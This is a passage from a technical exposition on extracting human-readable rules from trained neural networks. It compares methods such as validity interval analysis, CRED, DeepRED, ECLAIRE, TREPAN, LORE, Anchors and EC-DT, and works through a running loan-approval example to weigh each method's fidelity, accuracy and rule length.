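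The backward pass starts from the output. Suppose the proposed rule is "if an applicant has neither a job nor savings, refuse". Because h2 cannot be negative, the output sum can exceed 3 only if h1 exceeds 0.6. That requires the sum at h1 to exceed 7.4, but without a job or savings it is at most 5. This is again a contradiction, so the rule holds.

In a larger network, each range depends on many others, and Thrun uses linear programming to narrow them. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, given limits on other weighted sums. The logistic curve is not a weighted sum, but it always rises, so Thrun can convert a limit on a unit's activation into a limit on the sum it receives. The forward and backward passes repeat, and the ranges never widen.

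If the analysis finds a contradiction, the rule is certain to hold for every input it covers, not just for a sample of test cases. If it finds none, the rule may still be true, because the analysis treats each layer of weights separately and records only one range per unit. For example, a network might have three hidden units that stand for "neither debt nor guarantor", "debt without guarantor" and "debt with guarantor", and an output unit that fires if at least two of them are on. Nobody fits two of these descriptions, so the output unit never fires. But assuming that it fires does not require any particular hidden unit to be on, since the other two could be on instead. The analysis therefore cannot narrow any of the three ranges, and it finds no contradiction.

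Thrun could propose rules by starting from very general ones and splitting them until he could prove each part, or by starting from one example and widening the limits around it for as long as the proof succeeded. He used the second approach on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. The arm stood on a table, so some positions would have caused a collision, and he wanted rules for telling safe positions from unsafe ones.

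Some of the rules were very general. Starting from one position, with an upper and a lower limit on each of five joints, the method could drop eight of the ten limits, leaving the rule that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. This rule alone covered 17.1% of all possible positions, but covering the rest was much harder.

| Rules extracted | Share of all positions covered |
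|---|---|
| first 10 | 30.2% |
| first 100 | 47.8% |
| first 1,000 | 61.6% |
| first 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the positions on average, which does not fit these figures. Most of the later rules describe small regions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The boundary is curved and the rules describe boxes, so no finite number of them would fill the space. A person could learn something from the first ten rules, but ten thousand are too many to read.

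The proofs also cover only the network's outputs, not how the real arm behaves. If the network had learned the wrong height for the table, the method would prove rules that classify some collisions as safe.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues class validity interval analysis as eclectic, because it uses every weight in the network but writes no rules for individual units. Thrun deliberately avoided such rules. He argued that unit-by-unit extraction works only if a network has few connections, yes/no activations or special training, and that these requirements would discourage distributed representations, which people often credit for a network's ability to generalise. His approach is slow, since every proposed rule requires many runs of linear programming.

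### Letting the data choose the cut-offs

Sato and Tsukimoto's method, CRED, handles units that are partly on with less computation. It describes units with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions such as "is h1 above 0.9?". CRED builds the trees in two stages, according to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022). The first stage builds a tree that predicts the network's output from the activations of the hidden units. The second builds trees that predict, from the inputs, whether each condition in the first tree holds. Replacing those conditions with the input conditions that predict them gives rules from inputs to outputs.

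In the network with the output threshold of 4, the first tree would split h1 at the value that best separates approvals from refusals, which lies between 0.88 and 0.99. The second stage would derive the rule that h1 exceeds this value only when a, b and c all hold. With enough examples, CRED would recover the correct rule for all 32 kinds of applicant, whereas the on/off reading got nine wrong.

But the trees learn from examples that pass through the network, so they don't provide the proofs that Thrun's method offered. If the examples include nobody with both a debt and a guarantor, nothing in them would lead the trees to mention guarantors. CRED also works only on networks with a single hidden layer, according to *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022).

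That limit became a serious problem when deep networks spread. In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extended CRED to several hidden layers. DeepRED describes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, that layer in terms of the one before, and so on down to the inputs, then merges these rules. According to *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), DeepRED first prunes the less important parts of the network to make extraction easier.

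Merging can make the number of rules grow very quickly. Suppose every condition on a unit is replaced by two alternative rules, each with two conditions on the layer below. Substituting once gives two rules, twice gives eight and three times gives 128. A network with three hidden layers needs four substitutions, which give 32,768 rules before any simplification. Many of these would have contradictory conditions or repeat other rules, but a program has to generate them before it can discard them. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* considers DeepRED unsuitable for tasks with many inputs, such as classifying images.

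A successor, REM-D, merged rules as soon as it had generated them and used a newer tree-learning program, C5.0. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that REM-D's running time still grew exponentially with the depth of the network. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which removed the chain of substitutions. ECLAIRE takes each hidden layer separately, finds rules that predict the network's output from that layer, and expresses the conditions in those rules directly in terms of the inputs. It then combines the results from all layers into one rule set. The number of rules therefore adds up across layers instead of multiplying as it did in DeepRED. With the sizes assumed above, each layer would contribute eight rules, so three hidden layers would give 24. The actual reduction is smaller because a rule that spans several layers is likely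 to be longer.

In its developers' own tests on six tasks, ECLAIRE's rules had higher accuracy and fidelity than those from earlier decompositional methods and those learned from the data without a network. ECLAIRE also produced fewer rules than the best earlier decompositional methods and needed orders of magnitude less computing time and memory. The developers described it as the first polynomial-time decompositional algorithm that could handle both deep networks and large training sets. A later comparison found less favorable results for ECLAIRE.

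### Rules that keep the hidden units

That comparison comes from *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026), which solves the merging problem differently. Much like DeepRED, it works down from the output through each hidden layer and uses C5.0. But it leaves the conditions on hidden units in place instead of substituting the rules into each other. This produces a logic program, which a standard solver can run to predict the output. The program therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

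Their smallest example is a network that learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The extracted program has six rules. The answer is 0 if the first unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372. This happens if a certain unit in the first hidden layer is either at or below 0.223, which happens if both inputs are 0, or above 0.746, which requires both inputs to be 1. The sixth rule gives the answer 1 whenever the program cannot show that the condition for 0 holds. This form of negation is characteristic of answer set programming, the kind of logic programming they used.

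Someone could follow this chain much as a physician followed MYCIN's replies to HOW. But MYCIN's intermediate steps were about organisms and infections, while "at or below 0.223" describes only an activation.

Trieu and Son tested the system on artificial data. In the first set, each of 1,000 cases had ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer was the XOR of the first two after rounding. In the second set, the XOR also included the third number, which made the task harder.

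| | Two relevant numbers | Three relevant numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree learned directly from the data | 84.4% | 52.3% |
| Networks | 95.1–96.3% | 90.3–92.3% |
| Extracted logic programs | 92.6–94.0% | 80.7–83.4% |

The extracted programs were much more accurate than a tree learned without a network, so the hidden units helped to find the pattern. On the first set, the programs also beat ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED on every network that Trieu and Son tried. ECLAIRE's accuracy varied widely for a single design, from 99.5% on one fifth of the data to about 65% on another.

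Trieu and Son describe their programs as having high fidelity, but they measure fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, not by counting how often the two agree. The best pair in the first set had accuracies of 96.3% and 94.0%, so they could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of these two-way decisions. In the harder set, a network with 91.9% accuracy and a program with 83.4% could agree on as few as 75.3% of cases. The networks in the first set also had only one hidden layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about deeper networks.

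The system adds a way to examine the hidden units. Trieu and Son scored each unit by how often it appeared in the program's conditions and conclusions, and found that a few units accounted for most of the appearances. They then trained a network for the harder task with ten hidden units instead of 128. Its accuracy was 92.1%, about the same as before, and the extracted program reached 82.8%. Examining the units is more useful to an engineer than to a refused applicant, and Trieu and Son accept that a person might struggle to read the program.

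### When one unit is not one concept

One unit in the XOR network does not represent a yes/no concept. This unit, which has two cut-offs, has an activation of 0.22 when both inputs are 0, 0.70 or 0.75 when they differ, and 0.92 when both are 1. Its activation function ranges from −1 to 1, so a method that only checked whether the activation was positive would treat the unit as always on and discard it. With a single cut-off at 0.5, the unit would represent "at least one input is 1", which is accurate but not enough to compute XOR. The program succeeded because C5.0 could divide the unit's range into three.

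Extra cut-offs help much less when a concept is spread over many units, because a decision tree tests one unit at a time. Suppose an output depends on whether at least ten of 20 hidden units are on. A tree that classified every case correctly would need at least 184,756 branches ending in "yes", one for each set of ten. A tree learned from a thousand examples would be far smaller, but only because it was approximate. The M-of-N rule expresses this condition in one line, but it requires weights that fall into groups of similar values, which backpropagation does not tend to produce by itself.

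Errors from approximating individual units add up. If a network has 20 hidden units, and the rules for each one are wrong about a different 1% of inputs, the combined rules could be wrong about as many as 20%. Thrun warned in 1995 that such errors would accumulate in deep networks, and gave this as a reason to analyse the network as a whole.

The refused applicant does not need a name for h2, because substitution removes h2 from the rule she receives. Meaningless units harm her only by making that rule longer or less faithful. They matter more directly to anyone who wants to know how the network works. Zilke and colleagues hoped that hidden units in deep networks might represent complex, abstract concepts, which rules could then reveal. But a tree can always find some cut-off on a unit, so finding one is no evidence that the unit represents anything a person would recognise.

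Some researchers have therefore changed what they extract, or the network they extract it from. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* builds a small tree for each hidden layer, rather than extracting rules from inputs to outputs, and uses heatmaps to show which parts of the input each tree responds to. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, retrain the network so that its hidden units are easier to describe with yes/no rules. A bank could reasonably do this when designing a new system, but if it had already refused people with the old network, it would first have to check whether the retrained one still refused them.

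## How are rules learned from a network's answers alone?

Pedagogical methods use the network as a teacher. Someone chooses a set of inputs, records the network's output for each, and trains a readable surrogate model, usually a decision tree or a list of rules, on those pairs. The method never examines the hidden units, so it does not matter whether the network spreads a concept over many of them. The same procedure works on a network whose owner keeps the weights secret, and on programs that are not networks.

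Getting examples from loan records means waiting years to find out who repays, whereas a network classifies any applicant, real or invented, almost immediately. The network can therefore supply a practically unlimited number of examples, but somebody has to decide which ones to use.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented an algorithm called TREPAN. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the name a second meaning, "trees parroting networks". With the settings from Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN works as follows.

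1. Run every training example through the network and replace its true label with the network's output. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf n with the largest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those for which the leaf gives the network's output.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive there, invent enough inputs to make up the number and run them through the network. Every invented input must satisfy the conditions on the path to that leaf.
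4. Split the leaf in two with an M-of-N test.
5. Leave a new branch alone if it is very likely (95%) that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same output from the network.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when no leaf needs splitting or the tree contains 15 tests.

The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and gets 90% of them right scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it before a leaf that receives 5% and gets half of them right, which scores 0.025. Because the most useful tests come first, a user can stop growing the tree at any size and still have a reasonable one.

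Ordinary tree learning inevitably runs short of data as the tree grows. If each test halves a set of 303 patients, about 19 are left on each branch after four tests, which is too few to choose the next test well. Step 3 solves this problem because TREPAN can always get more examples.

In step 4, TREPAN first finds the single condition with the highest gain ratio, which is the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the network's output, divided by a measure of how finely the test splits the inputs. TREPAN then tries adding one condition at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, for as long as the ratio improves. On the loan network, with all 32 kinds of applicant equally common, the search would go like this.

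| Test at the top of the tree | Gain ratio |
|---|---|
| a | 0.11 |
| at least one of a and b | 0.25 |
| at least two of a, b and c | 0.55 |

Any further condition lowers the ratio, so the search stops there. The network refuses all 16 kinds of applicant who fail this test, so that branch needs no more tests. The network approves 12 of the other 16, so TREPAN splits them again and finds the test "no debt, or a guarantor", which separates the 12 from the remaining four. The tree now has two tests and agrees with the network on all 32 inputs. A tree that checked the three merits one at a time, and then the debt and the guarantor, would need 11 tests.

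### TREPAN's results

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, recognise two kinds of DNA sequence, and identify the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
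|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303 examples) | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (468) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA (20,000) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress (435) | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. The network was trained on the same data as C4.5, so TREPAN's advantage must come from what the network learned from those data and from the extra examples it could label. Researchers usually choose extraction tasks on which the network is more accurate than a tree trained directly on the data, since there is otherwise little reason to extract a tree from it.

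TREPAN's trees are small, but an M-of-N test contains several conditions. If we count conditions rather than tests, C4.5's trees were smaller on three of the four tasks. The exception was protein-coding DNA, where C4.5's tree had 155 conditions and TREPAN's had 36.

As with Trieu and Son's programs, similar accuracy did not guarantee high fidelity. The promoter tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet the two disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples. Only the network was right on about 8.7% of the examples, and only the tree was right on about 5.7%.

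Craven suspected that decision trees were poorly suited to representing the promoter networks, which gave significant weight to many of their 57 inputs. In his thesis, fidelity on this task rose to 89.1%. But Craven and Shavlik report in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that the trees from that later work contained an average of 105.5 conditions, compared with 23.8 in the first experiments.

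According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), M-of-N tests also become harder to search for when there are many inputs. Several later methods returned to ordinary tests. One of them comes from *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008), which tested a family of such methods on 16 datasets and found that its extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data.

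Frosst and Hinton used a different method in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). Each test in their tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of going right instead of left. Because the probabilities change gradually, backpropagation can train the whole tree on the network's outputs. A tree trained this way classified handwritten digits more accurately than one trained on the true labels, but less accurately than the network. A person can view each test's weights as a picture when the inputs are images, but a test on loan applicants would only be an oblique rule with a weight for every fact.

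### Which inputs to use

Suppose one branch of our lender has always told people with a debt to bring a guarantor before applying. Its files then contain nobody who has d without e. That leaves three combinations of d and e, each with eight combinations of the merits, or 24 kinds of applicant. On all 24, the network makes the same decision as the rule "approve if at least two of a, b and c hold".

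A program that learned only from these files would stop at that rule, and a test on more files from the same branch would show 100% fidelity. On all 32 inputs, however, the rule's fidelity is only 28/32, and our refused applicant is one of the four it gets wrong. A better learning program would not help, because the exact rule and the shorter one fit the 24 kinds equally well, and most programs choose the shorter.

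TREPAN could still find the exception, because it generates applicants by drawing each fact separately, according to how often it occurs in the training data. If the branch's three combinations of debt and guarantor are equally common in that data, a third of its applicants have a debt and a third have no guarantor. About one in nine generated applicants would therefore have a debt and no guarantor. The network rejects all of these, which is more disagreement than step 5 allows, so TREPAN would add the second test.

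Drawing facts separately can also produce inputs that never occur. With patient records, for example, it would generate men who are pregnant. Craven found that this was a serious problem in diagnosing faults in telephone circuits, where many of the measurements depend on one another. TREPAN's fidelity there was 89.3%, and it rose to over 95% when he stopped it from generating inputs. He concluded that the generated circuits had lowered its fidelity. He had already let TREPAN re-estimate the frequencies on each branch, which captures some of the dependence, but this made almost no difference to fidelity on any of his six tasks.

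On three of the other tasks, fidelity was clearly lower without invented inputs. Sampling every possible value equally often, without regard to the data, reduced fidelity on three of the six tasks. But Craven measured fidelity on real test examples, which favours methods that concentrate on typical inputs. He points out that uniform sampling is reasonable for someone who wants a description that is equally faithful for all possible inputs. The engineers with the drug pump would want that, because the dangerous inputs may be rare.

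We can calculate how many inputs to check, but the result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those checked. Suppose we fix a rule in advance and it agrees with the network on all n randomly drawn inputs. If the two disagreed on more than 1% of inputs overall, the chance of this agreement would be below 0.99ⁿ, which falls under 5% at n = 299. A tree fitted to the same inputs it is checked on needs more, because the program chose it for agreeing with them. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which calculates how many examples and tests a tree needs for this type of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

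299 files from the branch that requires guarantors would all be consistent with the shorter rule. The resulting guarantee would cover only that branch's applicants, not the woman who applied elsewhere.

### Rules for one applicant

A person who reads a surrogate for the whole network usually can't tell where it is faithful to the network. Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason Anchors explains single decisions instead. The boundary between approvals and refusals may be very complicated overall but simple near one applicant.

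*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea. Its method, LORE, generates neighbours of the applicant with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best. It aims for half of them to get the same decision as the applicant and half to get the opposite one, so that the sample covers both sides of the boundary. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), LORE measures closeness by adding up mismatches on categories, such as type of job, and differences on numbers, such as age.

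LORE then trains a decision tree on the neighbours. The applicant's path through the tree becomes the rule for her decision. The paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changes become counterfactual rules. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. Under the rule for this decision, the system denies loans to people aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. Under one counterfactual rule, it grants the loan to someone over 25 who asks for no more than 5,000. Under the other, it grants the loan to a clerk with a car.

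We can see where such an explanation stops applying by training a tree on six applications, our refused applicant's own and the five versions that each reverse one answer. The network approved only two, the one without the debt and the one with a guarantor, so the tree would be "refuse if there is a debt and no guarantor, otherwise approve".

| Applicants compared | Tree agrees with the network |
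|---|---|
| at most one answer different | 6 of 6 |
| at most two answers different | 12 of 16 |
| all | 20 of 32 |

The first half of the tree is correct for every applicant, because the network rejects all debtors without guarantors. All the errors come from the second half, "otherwise approve", which ignores the merits and is the part an applicant would act on. LORE could learn about the merits too if the sample included more distant neighbours, but the explanation doesn't show how widely it applies.

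Guidotti and colleagues define a counterfactual rule by the local tree's decision, not the network's, so a loan applicant could make the recommended change and be refused again. A lender can easily prevent this by running the changed application through the network before giving the advice.

Anchors has a more limited aim. The rule it returns, called an anchor, must give the network's output for at least 95% of the inputs that meet its conditions. This share is the anchor's precision. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions, which the method tries to maximize. To estimate precision on tabular data, the method creates inputs that meet the conditions, taking each input's other values from a single row of real data. This preserves some of the dependence between values that TREPAN's method loses.

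For our applicant, the rule "debt and no guarantor" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 8/32, or 25%. The simplest search, which adds the condition that gives the highest precision at each step, might miss this rule. With all 32 inputs equally likely, it would start with "no earlier loan repaid", which has a precision of 13/16, compared with 12/16 for either debt or the missing guarantor. It would then add those two and end with all three conditions, which cover only four inputs and wrongly suggest that her lack of a repaid loan mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues extend the search to several partial rules at once, which makes this less likely.

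Precision also depends on the other applicants in the data. Suppose only one debtor in 20 has a guarantor, and half of those have two merits. The network then refuses 97.5% of debtors, so "has a debt" is a valid anchor on its own. Our applicant would learn that people with debts get refused, but not that a guarantor could have changed the decision.

An anchor gives no information about people who do not meet its conditions. This clear limit protects readers from applying it too widely, but it also means that the applicant cannot learn from an anchor what would happen if she cleared her debt. LORE is designed to answer that question, though its answer is less certain.

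### NeuroRule and three medical datasets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) returns to rules for the whole network, evolving rule sets that imitate it. (An unrelated method from the 1990s has the same name.) Each rule has conditions such as "this measurement exceeds that threshold" and votes for a diagnosis with a certain strength. The rule set chooses the diagnosis with the most votes, or uses a default rule if no other rule applies.

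The program starts with 100 rule sets. Over 200 generations, it combines and alters them, favouring those that agree with the network on the most inputs. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. It keeps rule sets that balance the two aims differently, instead of adding the aims into one score.

Kodavanti and colleagues used data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each, they trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units only on patients whose measurements were in the middle of the range. They tried middle groups of 80%, 90% and 95%, and also tested everything on the patients with extreme values. Accuracies are averages over ten runs. These are the results for breast cancer with the 80% split.

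| | Conditions | Accuracy, middle patients | Accuracy, extreme patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | | 100% | 75.9% |
| Rules rewarded for agreement | 38.6 | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| Rules also rewarded for brevity | 1.5 | 94.7% | 92.5% |

Rewarding brevity here cut the number of conditions from about 39 to 1.5 without reducing accuracy. The paper gives the first figure as 38.625, which cannot be the average of ten whole numbers, so some runs seem to be missing from it. In the 18 such comparisons across all three datasets and splits, rewarding brevity raised accuracy in eight, lowered it in nine and left it the same in one, and the changes were small. The shorter rule sets were about as good as the longer ones and far easier to read, but the paper's claim that they generally performed better is too strong.

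These accuracies are measured against the patients' true diagnoses. If they were measured against the network's own output, the network would score 100%, but it scores 75.9% on the extreme patients. Although the program rewards rules that agree with the network, the paper does not report how often they agreed on the test patients.

For the middle patients with the 80% split, we can work out how often the rules agreed with the network. The network was right about all of these patients, so the rules agreed with it exactly when they were right, which was 94.7% of the time. For the extreme patients, we can only set limits. The long rule sets had an accuracy of 90.9% and the network 75.9%, so they agreed on between 66.8% and 85.0% of these patients. The short rule sets agreed with the network on at most 83.4%.

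Kodavanti and colleagues present the higher accuracy on extreme patients as a strength, and it would be one for a hospital that wanted to use the rules for diagnosis. But a doctor who used them to explain the network's diagnoses would be wrong about at least 15% of these patients, which is an example of Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma. A rule set with one or two conditions also cannot show everything the network depends on. It may show only that one measurement is enough to diagnose most patients.

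It isn't clear that the network was needed to find such rules. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rule sets directly from the true diagnoses. Without a reward for brevity, the rules that imitated the network were more accurate than these in 15 of the 18 comparisons, perhaps because the network had smoothed out errors in the data. When they rewarded brevity in both methods, imitation was better in only eight. This somewhat supports Rudin's argument that one should use a readable model in the first place instead of a surrogate.

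In a final experiment, the researchers assumed that the original data were no longer available. They generated as many cases as the original dataset contained, drawing each measurement at random between its minimum and maximum, and recorded the network's outputs. The rules evolved from these cases were less accurate on real patients in 17 of 18 comparisons and equally accurate in the other. Accuracy fell by three percentage points on average and by 7.5 at most.

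Their explanation is that the network is unreliable where it had few training examples, and that the rules copied its behaviour there. This is plausible, because random values can easily form combinations that no patient has, such as a cell nucleus with a large radius and a tiny area. If so, the new rules might well be more faithful to the network on random inputs than the old ones. But on the middle breast-cancer patients, where accuracy and agreement are the same, the new rules were less faithful, at 92.7% compared with 94.7% for the old ones. For most of the other groups, we can't tell from the published figures whether fidelity rose or fell. The researchers could easily find out, because their program already counts agreements with the network in every generation and would only have to do the same for the test patients.

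## Can extracted rules be exact, short and quick to find at once?

We found a one-sentence rule for the loan network with a few lines of arithmetic, and it matches the network on all 32 inputs. Most networks don't have rules that are exact, short and quick to find. A computer can rewrite many trained networks as rules that give the same output on every input, but the rules are often too numerous or complicated to read, and each extra hidden unit can roughly double the time needed to extract them.

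### Cutting a network into linear pieces

Most networks today use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero if its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If the loan network used ReLUs in place of steps, h1 would equal 4a + 4b + 4c + d − 7 and h2 would equal 5d − 3e − 4, each whenever its sum is positive. To keep the same decisions, we would also have to change the output unit, which would then approve if h1 − 10h2 exceeds zero.

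Once we know which hidden units are on, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Two hidden units can be on or off in four ways.

| h1 | h2 | Output sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | refuse |
| off | on | −10(5d − 3e − 4) | refuse |
| on | off | 4a + 4b + 4c + d − 7 | approve |
| on | on | 4a + 4b + 4c − 49d + 30e + 33 | refuse |

In the last row, h2 is on. This requires a debt and no guarantor, so the sum is 4(a + b + c) − 16, which is at most −4. A tree that tests whether h1 is on, and then whether h2 is on, therefore always makes the same decision as the network.

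Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned this observation into an algorithm, EC-DT, for networks of any depth. EC-DT builds a tree with one level of questions for each hidden unit. On each path, it removes the outgoing weights of every unit that is off and multiplies the remaining weights together, layer by layer, until each condition is a weighted sum of the original inputs. It then deletes paths whose conditions contradict each other. For example, a network can compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1) with one hidden unit that is on when x₁ − x₂ is positive and another that is on when x₂ − x₁ is positive. The two units can't both be on, so three of the four paths remain. Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) also represents an entire network as a tree with identical outputs.

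Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on networks with two hidden layers of five units each and compared it with C5, a tree-learning program trained on the networks' outputs. The table gives averages for four of their 20 tasks. EC-DT's fidelity was 100% on all of them.

| | C5: fidelity | C5: rules | C5: conditions per rule | EC-DT: rules | EC-DT: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a room occupied? | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
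| Is a pixel human skin? | 91.9% | 48.3 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 11 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 84.9% | 86.4 | 6.7 | 109.9 | 11 |
| Driving simulated sheep | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9 |

Ten hidden units have 1,024 possible on/off patterns, but the exact trees are much smaller than they could have been because many patterns are contradictory and the researchers pruned the trees. They measured the 100% on test examples, whereas the unpruned conversion is exact for every input.

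The exact trees have fewer rules than C5's on two of the tasks, but their rules are much harder to read. One of C5's rules classifies a pixel as skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value is at most 157 and its red value is above 231. An exact rule for the same task has 11 conditions, the first of which is −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. Oblique rules like this are as hard to dispute as the weights they come from. On room occupancy, where the network had apparently learned something simple, C5 was nearly exact with two or three readable rules.

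Time is a more serious limit. Converting networks with 10, 20 and 30 hidden units, all trained on HIGGS, took 1.94 seconds, 34 minutes and 24 days respectively. Each ten extra units multiplied the time by roughly a thousand, which is consistent with the time doubling with every added unit. At that rate, converting a network with 40 hidden units would take about 67 years.

### Exact lists for yes/no facts

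If the inputs are categories instead of measurements, the exact rules can avoid weighted sums. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, describe a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The first hidden unit is on only if 4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big exceeds 5. Each tomato has one colour and one size, so a red one that is medium or big gets 6, a small red one exactly 5, and a yellow one at most 3. Their algorithm works out such conditions for the first layer, records the weighted sum that applies under each, and passes both on to the next layer. For this network, the two resulting rules are that a tomato is ripe if it is red and big, or if it is red and medium.

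Lal and Mithal applied the algorithm to four standard datasets, using networks with only six and three units in their two hidden layers. The full rule lists agree with the networks on every input, but three of the four are probably too long for anyone to read in full. Lal and Mithal shortened the lists by dropping every rule that no training example satisfied.

| | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
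|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The income list lost 96% of its rules and hardly any fidelity, because most of the rules described combinations that nobody in the data had. The last column is less reassuring. On nursery admissions, dropping 38 rules was enough to misrepresent almost half of the network's errors. (The percentages fit totals of 32 and 13 errors in the last two rows, so they are rough.)

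We should expect this, because the list contains only rules for the answer "yes" and anything it does not cover counts as "no". A shortened list can therefore disagree with the network only where the network answers "yes" to an unfamiliar combination, and such answers are especially likely to be wrong. If a lender wanted to know why its network had wrongly approved someone, the shortened list might well lack the relevant rule.

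Lal and Mithal conclude that the lists can be pruned safely. Their figures support this for income but not for nursery admissions. There, a tree trained on the network's answers reproduced 87.5% of the errors, far more than the shortened list did.

Part of the length comes from a shortcut in the algorithm. Every rule must give values for the facts in order, without skipping any. This makes rules from different units much faster to combine, but it splits general rules into narrower ones. With the facts in the order a to e, the loan policy needs eight rules with 36 conditions in total, instead of six rules with 18. "Approve if a and b hold and d does not" skips c, so it has to become two rules, one for applicants with a repaid loan and one for those without.

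### Exact rules that nobody could read

Some policies need many rules whatever method extracts them, at least when each rule can only join conditions with "and". The unit with 20 equal weights, for example, needed 184,756 rules. Even a unit that fires when at least five of its ten inputs are on needs 252, one for every set of five inputs.

The M-of-N form shortens the list to "at least 5 of 10". Alexander and Mozer's method matches a unit's weights to templates, each of which is a region of possible weights that corresponds to one symbolic expression. The templates include M-of-N expressions, so the method could find this rule.

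A worse case is parity, where the output should be 1 if an odd number of ten inputs are 1. Changing any one input always changes the answer, so a rule that leaves out an input is wrong in half of the cases it covers. Every exact rule must therefore mention all ten inputs, and so covers only one case. The 512 cases with an odd number of ones need 512 rules with 5,120 conditions in total, which is no better than a table of the answers.

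A network needs only ten hidden step units to compute the same thing. The first fires if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units, subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, and fires if the result is above 0.5. If three inputs are 1, the first three hidden units fire and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output unit fires and the answer is "odd".

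The network is small because its units can count how many inputs are on, which plain rules can't do. Parity takes five rules if we allow the form "exactly M of N" (exactly 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 of 10), and only one if we allow the word "odd". The minimum length of an exact rule set therefore depends on its vocabulary as well as on the network, and whoever chooses the vocabulary has to guess in advance what kind of pattern the network has learned.

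No vocabulary can give every network a short description. With ten yes/no inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, since each of the 1,024 input combinations can have either of two outputs. An alphabet of 64 characters allows fewer than 2⁶⁰¹ texts of up to 100 characters. Almost all policies therefore have no description that short in any language, although a large enough network could compute each of them. Trained networks are not random policies, and most have presumably learned some regularity that a person could state, but nothing guarantees that all of a network's behaviour is regular.

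### The cost of checking one rule

We could ask whether a single proposed rule holds instead of extracting a complete list. One applicant who meets the rule's conditions but gets a different decision than the rule predicts would refute it, and we could confirm the counterexample by running the network once. If the rule is true, there may be no comparably simple proof.

Questions of this type, where every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, belong to the class co-NP. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The hardest questions in the class are called co-NP-complete. A quick method for any one of them would yield a quick method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In the class NP, every "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if it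 is at least as difficult as everything in NP.

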